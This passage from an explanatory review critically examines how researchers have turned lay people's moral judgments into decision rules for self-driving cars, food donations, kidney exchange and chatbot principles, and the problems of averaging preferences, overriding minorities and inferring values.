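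The design probably makes the effect look somewhat larger than it is. The bot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time. The neutral condition mixed high and low ratings, so any drift there would largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but choosing the direction of each argument at random would have been a cleaner test.

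A language model interviewer could unintentionally sway people's answers because of its training or a badly written prompt. The usual check, asking the same questions again two weeks later, might then be misleading. If the influence lasts, people will repeat the shifted answer and appear to hold a settled view. To detect the influence, researchers need to record people's answers before the interview and compare the changes with those in a group that had no interview.

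### When the presentation shifts the model

Models are also sensitive to how a question is presented. In Abdel Haq and colleagues' experiment, the order of the two life stories affected GPT-5.4's choices about five times as much as people's when the model answered at once, and in the opposite direction. When it reasoned first, the effect was 1.7 times as large as in people and in the same direction. For some of the models Dickerson and colleagues tested, the rate of indecision changed when another undecided answer, such as "I need more information", replaced the coin flip.

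An interviewer model has to summarise a person's answers in a values card, and the order and wording of the transcript might affect the summary. If someone mentions fairness early on and ends with a moving story about a parent, the model may put the parent first on the card even if the person thinks fairness matters more. Researchers can check for order effects by having the model write the card several times, reordering the parts of the interview each time. If the cards disagree, the respondent should decide between them.

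## Systems built on lay people's answers

Most systems built on lay people's answers are research models, tested only on simulated or past cases. The main exceptions are chatbots. Public input has changed a few passages in the documents that guide them.

### A million models averaged into one

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* used the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas to build a program that could choose for a self-driving car. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a separate set of weights to each of 1,303,778 visitors and then averaged them. The car would use the program only when it could not avoid a dilemma and the law did not settle the matter. The program would then score each possible outcome with the average weights and pick the highest.

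The program describes an outcome with 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many belong to each of 20 character types, and how many there are in total.

The researchers averaged the individual models into one because a car has no time to run a million models in a crash. To see how much averaging changed the decisions, they compared the averaged model's choices with the result of a vote among the individual models, which they estimated by sampling. The two agreed in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten.

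The 98.2% figure compares two calculations that start from the same fitted models, so it doesn't measure how well those models describe people. Visitors made only about 14 choices each, which is very little data for estimating 23 weights. In a simulation with 20 invented voters and ten features, the fitted models picked the right group decision 84.3% of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4% after 100.

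Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out when they combine so many people's answers. That is plausible for careless clicks, but combining answers doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, such as any bias that arose because no visitor could answer "treat them equally".

Voting also plays a smaller part in the system than the title suggests. The researchers proved that once they have a single averaged model, all the common voting rules accept the option with the highest average score, so the choice of rule, which can matter a great deal in an election, makes no difference.

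Noothigattu and colleagues call their implementation a proof of concept, and the tests they report used only invented voters and website data. Since then, it has mainly served as a test case for other researchers, including critics of averaging.

### A food charity's stakeholders

Several of the same researchers tried the approach with people who knew the decisions firsthand. 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to collect surplus food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. A staff member has to decide which of several hundred organisations gets each donation. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues asked donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to design an algorithm for making that choice.

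Stakeholders compared pairs of organisations that could receive a donation. Pardeshi and colleagues describe eight features on which the options differed, including travel time, the organisation's size, local poverty, and the number of weeks since it last received a donation. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare it with the fitted model, and keep whichever represented them better. They could therefore reject a model that misrepresented their views, an option that visitors to the Moral Machine did not have.

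The system then used a voting rule, the Borda count, to combine the models' rankings for each donation. With three possible recipients, a recipient gets two points for each model that ranks it first, one for each that ranks it second and none for each that ranks it third. Suppose three models rank the recipients X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X gets six points and Y gets seven, so Y wins although most models rank X first. The rule favors options that many people find acceptable. Participants also decided how much voting power each group should have, and gave the staff the most.

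The individual models were much more accurate than those in the Moral Machine project. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, many stakeholders answered up to 100 comparisons, and the models predicted roughly 90% of their choices. The higher accuracy is probably due in part to the larger number of answers and the stakeholders' knowledge.

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on past donations, and it spread food more evenly among recipients than the staff had. The project tested the design process with real stakeholders but only simulated the allocations, so it can't show whether dispatchers would follow the recommendations or volunteers would accept the trips.

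Researchers kept using the stakeholders' answers long after they were collected. Pardeshi and colleagues used models of 18 stakeholders to test methods for learning welfare functions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) used 45 comparisons from each of 19 participants, along with answers from the kidney surveys. Both studies used the data to examine how to combine preferences, not to allocate food.

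### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Freedman and colleagues gave people's values a smaller role. Their algorithm considers only the solutions that complete the most transplants possible, then picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight.

Their survey respondents compared every pair of eight patient types, which varied by age (30 or 70), drinking (one drink a month or five a day) and health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). The researchers pooled the answers in a single Bradley-Terry model. A 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other major health problem got a weight of 1. The same person with skin cancer in remission got 0.236, and a 70-year-old who drank heavily and had skin cancer in remission got 0.003.

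These numbers measure how often people chose a patient, not how much good a transplant would do. Noothigattu and colleagues object that if 90% of people prefer a young patient to an old one, that doesn't mean society values the young patient nine times as much. Freedman and colleagues tested how much this mattered by keeping the patient types in the same order but replacing their weights with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993. The share of each type that received a kidney in the simulations hardly changed.

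The two sets of weights can still break an individual tie differently. For example, one solution might save the most-favoured and the least-favoured type of patient, while another saves two 30-year-olds who rarely drank and have cancer in remission. The first solution wins by 1.003 to 0.472 under the original weights, but the second wins by 1.998 to 1.993 under the evenly spaced weights. Presumably such cases were rare in the simulations or cancelled out.

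The simulations covered five years of daily matching, repeated 20 times. About 61.7% of patients found a match with or without the weights. Without them, each type of patient did about equally well, but with them the most-favoured type was matched nearly twice as often as the least-favoured. Almost all of the difference fell on pairs whose blood types made them hard to match, such as those in which the patient had type O blood. The algorithm could usually find other patients a kidney whatever their weight. A seemingly mild tie-breaking rule can therefore severely affect patients who are already hard to match.

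Freedman and colleagues did not advocate using the weights in a real exchange. They said this would require more attribute levels, advice from medical experts, and a say for patients, donors and surgeons. All their results come from simulations.

In a follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) estimated the distribution of weights across the population instead of assuming that a single set could represent everyone. Whenever a new patient and donor join the simulated exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random from this distribution and uses it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. A patient whose type most people rank low will therefore sometimes be ranked high.

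This version, too, was only simulated. The recipients stood higher in the drawn rankings than under the original algorithm, and there were no fewer transplants. This is weak evidence of an improvement, because the new algorithm maximised scores from the same draws the researcher used to judge it. It does show that a system can reflect disagreement without saving fewer people.

### A goal function from 87 students

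In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (December 2025), Gros, Kester and colleagues set out to build an "ethical goal function", a formula that scores a vehicle's possible actions by their moral attributes. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, 78% of them students, and analysed the answers of 87.

Each participant answered 24 of 30 questions. Each question described two actions the vehicle could take, and participants could choose one or neither. The actions differed on six attributes with up to four levels each. In "critical" questions, both actions led to severe injury or death. In the others, the worst physical outcome was a minor injury.

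Under the formula, if only one action risks severe harm, the vehicle takes the other. If both or neither do, it adds up each action's weights from a logit model and takes the action with the higher total. The table lists the weights for critical cases.

| Attribute | Weight of each level |
|---|---|
| Physical harm | severe injury 0.45; death −0.70 |
| Psychological harm | moderate distress −0.99; severe trauma −1.54 |
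| Victim's responsibility for the danger | full 0; partial −1.40; none −1.89; victim of outside factors −1.47 |
| Victim's age | over 80, 0; 50 to 70, −0.33; 20 to 49, −1.77; child −1.30 |
| Legality of the vehicle's action | legal 0; minor infraction −1.71; moderate −1.24; severe −1.87 |
| Environmental harm | minimal 0; low 0.49; moderate −0.41; high −0.60 |

Some of these weights would lead to strange choices. Suppose a vehicle can either stay in its lane and kill someone, or briefly enter a bus lane, a minor infraction, and severely injure that person instead. If everything else is equal, staying in the lane scores −0.70 and entering the bus lane scores 0.45 − 1.71, or −1.26, so the vehicle would stay in its lane and kill the person. Yet all the participants said that physical harm should always be taken into account, and only 13% said the same of legality.

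The formula also gives more protection to a 30-year-old than to a child, and it penalises a minor infraction more than a moderate one. These results probably reflect estimation errors rather than the students' opinions. The margins of error are wide, and many of the estimates are so strongly correlated that the model could not cleanly separate the effects of different attributes.

Gros and colleagues removed or merged some of the overlapping levels before testing the model's predictions. The simplified version predicted 63.8% of the choices between the two actions, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the test used the simplified version, this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the weights in the table.

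It also comes from an easy test. The researchers divided the data into five parts and predicted each part from the other four. The parts contained 417 or 418 choices, which are not multiples of 24, so they must have split up participants' answers instead of setting aside whole participants. The test therefore measures how well the model predicts more answers from largely the same people, almost certainly to the same 30 questions. A vehicle on the road would mostly face situations that were not in the survey.

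No single formula could have predicted these answers very well. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (everyone agrees), was only 0.29. If answers were split about evenly between the two actions overall, an alpha of 0.29 means that two students would have disagreed on the same question about 35% of the time. Even a model that knew the majority's answer to every question would then have predicted at most about 77% of individual answers. Some of the prediction error therefore comes from disagreement among the students, which better statistics could not remove.

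The sample is a larger problem than the accuracy. The title refers to "societal preferences", but 98% of participants were under 35 and only 8% mainly travelled by car. The list of attributes also came largely from an earlier study, *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles* (Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, 2025), in which 100 people recruited on a campus rated how relevant various considerations were.

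Gros and colleagues call the function a proof of concept. They plan to show people simulated decisions and the reasons for them, then revise the function in response. The data are good enough for that, since a first draft only has to give people something specific to criticise. The bus-lane case would be a good place to start. Putting the weights in a vehicle would need stronger evidence, and nobody had yet tried the function even in a driving simulation.

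### When the average overrides a minority

When agreement is low, how a designer combines people's weights matters. Suppose ten people answer a kidney survey. Seven give a year of life a weight of 0.10 and a dependent child a weight of 0.20, so a child counts as much as 2 years of life to them. The other three give a year 0.03 and a child 0.45, so a child counts as much as 15 years.

| | Weight per year | Weight per child | Years that one child is worth |
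|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (7 people) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Minority (3 people) | 0.03 | 0.45 | 15 |
| Average of all ten | 0.079 | 0.275 | about 3.5 |

Suppose that patient A would gain more years than patient B, but B has one more child. The two groups disagree when the difference is 3 to 14 years, which is 12 cases in whole years. With the average weights, B gets the kidney only when the difference is 3 years, so the minority, which favors B in all 12 cases, gets its choice in one of them (8%) although it makes up 30% of the group.

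Voting on each case would be worse for them, because they would lose all 12. The averaged rate of 3.5 years is a compromise between the two groups' rates, but a kidney cannot be divided, so whenever the groups disagree about who should receive it, the decision still follows one group's preference.

The result also depends on how consistently people answer, since more consistent respondents get larger weights. If the minority's weights were three times as large but in the same ratio, nobody's view of what a child is worth would change, yet the average rate would rise to 5.6 years and the minority would win three of the 12 disputes.

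In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analysed the averaging step in Noothigattu and colleagues' system. They assumed two groups, each with members who all agree with one another, and scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size so that people who answered more consistently did not count for more. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree on more cases. In their set-up, a 30% minority wins about 30% of disputes when the groups disagree on one case in six, 26% when they disagree on half, and 13% when they disagree on five in six.

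People could also misreport their weights. In the kidney example, the majority could claim to give a child a weight of only 0.033. The average rate would then fall to exactly 2 years, and the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues proved that a majority can always misreport in a way that gets this result, whatever the minority reports. In any equilibrium, where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed, no equilibrium exists.

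This second result depends on people knowing roughly how large the groups are and what the others will report. Anonymous survey respondents rarely know that, and they answer questions about cases instead of stating weights. The result is a more realistic worry for a system like the food charity's, where a few dozen people with opposing interests may know one another. The first result is more serious because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

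### Ways to give a minority its share

The obvious fixes have drawbacks. Taking the median of each weight instead of the average removes the incentive to exaggerate, but if people split into two groups whose members agree with each other, the median is the majority's weight and the minority loses every dispute. Choosing one person at random and following that person's weights lets a 30% minority win 30% of disputes, and nobody gains by lying. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who find this unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. Freedman's random draws for kidney patients follow a similar idea, though they spread the chance over many small decisions.

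A system that makes many decisions can also track whose preferences it has followed, so that each group gets its share over the whole series. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) examined rules that aim to do this and tested some on Moral Machine data. A single model trained on everyone's pooled answers behaved much like ordinary approval voting, which suggests that pooling leans towards the majority. Proportional rules would suit a food charity that allocates donations every day, but they are harder to defend in a self-driving car, where whether a child is spared could depend on which group's view the car followed in the last crash.

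A latent-class model identifies the groups first. It assumes that respondents belong to a few hidden classes, each with its own weights, and estimates the weights and the size of each class from the answers. In the kidney example, it should estimate that 70% of people value a child at 2 years and 30% at 15, instead of giving a rate of 3.5 that nobody holds. Gros and colleagues suggest this approach for their own data, and Noothigattu and colleagues propose a similar one, summarising their million models with a few typical ones.

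After finding the classes, a designer still has to decide what to do about them. A kidney program must give the organ to either A or B, so its designer has to choose between averaging, voting, drawing lots and keeping count. A chatbot, however, can use different weights for different users, at least where nobody else bears the consequences.

The method also needs a lot of data. With 87 students, the estimates for a class of 10 or 15 people would be very rough. An analyst chooses how many classes to look for, and a small minority can disappear into a larger class. Some classes may reflect noise, as with the supposedly "disengaged" group in Carroll and colleagues' survey of AI principles. Still, knowing what the public is divided over is useful even when the system must follow one rule, because designers can see which decisions need discussion before anyone automates them.

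### Principles for Claude

Public input to language models has mostly taken the form of written rules. This avoids averaging numbers, but disagreement remains a problem. In a 2023 experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on whether they agreed with short statements of principle and could add their own. They did not see any chatbot replies.

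The voting took place on Polis, an online platform that groups participants who vote alike. To favour statements with support in every group, the researchers scored each one by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. If 95% of a large group and 30% of a small one agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29. A statement that 72% of each group supports scores about 0.52 and ranks higher, even if the first has more supporters overall.

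This protects a minority from rules it rejects, but it doesn't give the minority any rules of its own, and it tends to leave out the questions on which people are most divided. The final document omits statements that put the common good before individual liberty, or the reverse. A chatbot will still face such conflicts, and something other than the public's principles will determine how it handles them.

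The researchers reworded the chosen statements as instructions and trained a model on them. They trained a second model the same way on Anthropic's own principles. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than the comparison model on a standard test covering nine characteristics, such as age and disability. The two models did about equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, the public's model tended to recast the question in positive terms rather than refuse. The principles seem to have influenced the model's behaviour, but participants were not asked whether they preferred the result.

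That model was a research experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle from this research on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, the company replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains its reasoning, after seeking comments from outside experts, a narrower consultation than a public vote.

### Example replies for OpenAI

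In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, *Collective alignment*, participants ranked example replies and explained their rankings. A language model given the Model Spec then ranked the same replies. Where the two rankings differed, OpenAI looked for a change to the Model Spec that might explain and remove the disagreement.

The participants' answers were thus interpreted twice, first to decide what the existing text implied and then to decide what people had objected to. OpenAI's staff made the final decisions and held back on some changes that participants had tended to favour, such as allowing erotica for adults and political content tailored to a particular audience. The company had reasons for caution, including the risk of large-scale political targeting. But because it could refuse any result, the process was a consultation rather than collective control.

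This is the clearest case here of lay people's judgments changing a document behind a widely used system, because OpenAI uses the Model Spec to guide how it trains its models. It is harder to say how much those judgments changed the system itself, because OpenAI did not report a comparison like Anthropic's between a model trained on the old text and one trained on the new text. The later *CoVal* data are more informative about people's reasons, since participants scored the criteria for a good reply as well as the replies.

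### The value or the style

People's reasons matter because a ranking does not show what they liked about a reply. The reply they prefer may be kinder, but it may also be longer or more formal. A model trained on such choices could learn the style instead of the value. Choice experiments guard against this by varying the attributes separately, but ordinary chatbot replies differ in many ways at once.

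In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models pick up a user's values or the surface features of the options the user chooses. They showed a model a series of choices by an invented user in which a value and a surface feature always went together. For example, the user might always prefer an option that avoids harm and uses formal language to one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance in informal language or justice in formal language.

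Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the models predicted the option with the user's value only 30% of the time and the option with the surface feature the other 70%. Every model scored below 50%, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall.

Giving the models more examples did not raise their scores, which were 31%, 30% and 30% after 5, 20 and 40 choices. This is to be expected, since each extra example contained the same coincidence. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the score to 25%, because they often focused on the surface features. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the score only to 33%.

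The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a low score isn't strictly a mistake. Someone who always picks formal, harm-avoiding options may be choosing them for their formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not report how people do on the same task. In their checks, human participants correctly predicted 91% of choices, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred. The benchmark shows which explanation models tend to follow when the examples support both, and most designers would want them to follow the other one.

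The study also put the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them, so it doesn't directly show what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model on people's choices. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The examples were deliberately extreme in that value and style always matched, whereas in real data they at least sometimes don't.

The models predicted choices accurately when the researchers told them which value each option represented, so the difficulty seems to lie in inferring the value from the choices. This is a reason to collect written principles, or choices with reasons, rather than rankings alone. A developer who has only rankings can apply the same test by collecting extra pairs in which the kinder reply is shorter or less formal, and checking whether the trained model still prefers the kinder reply.
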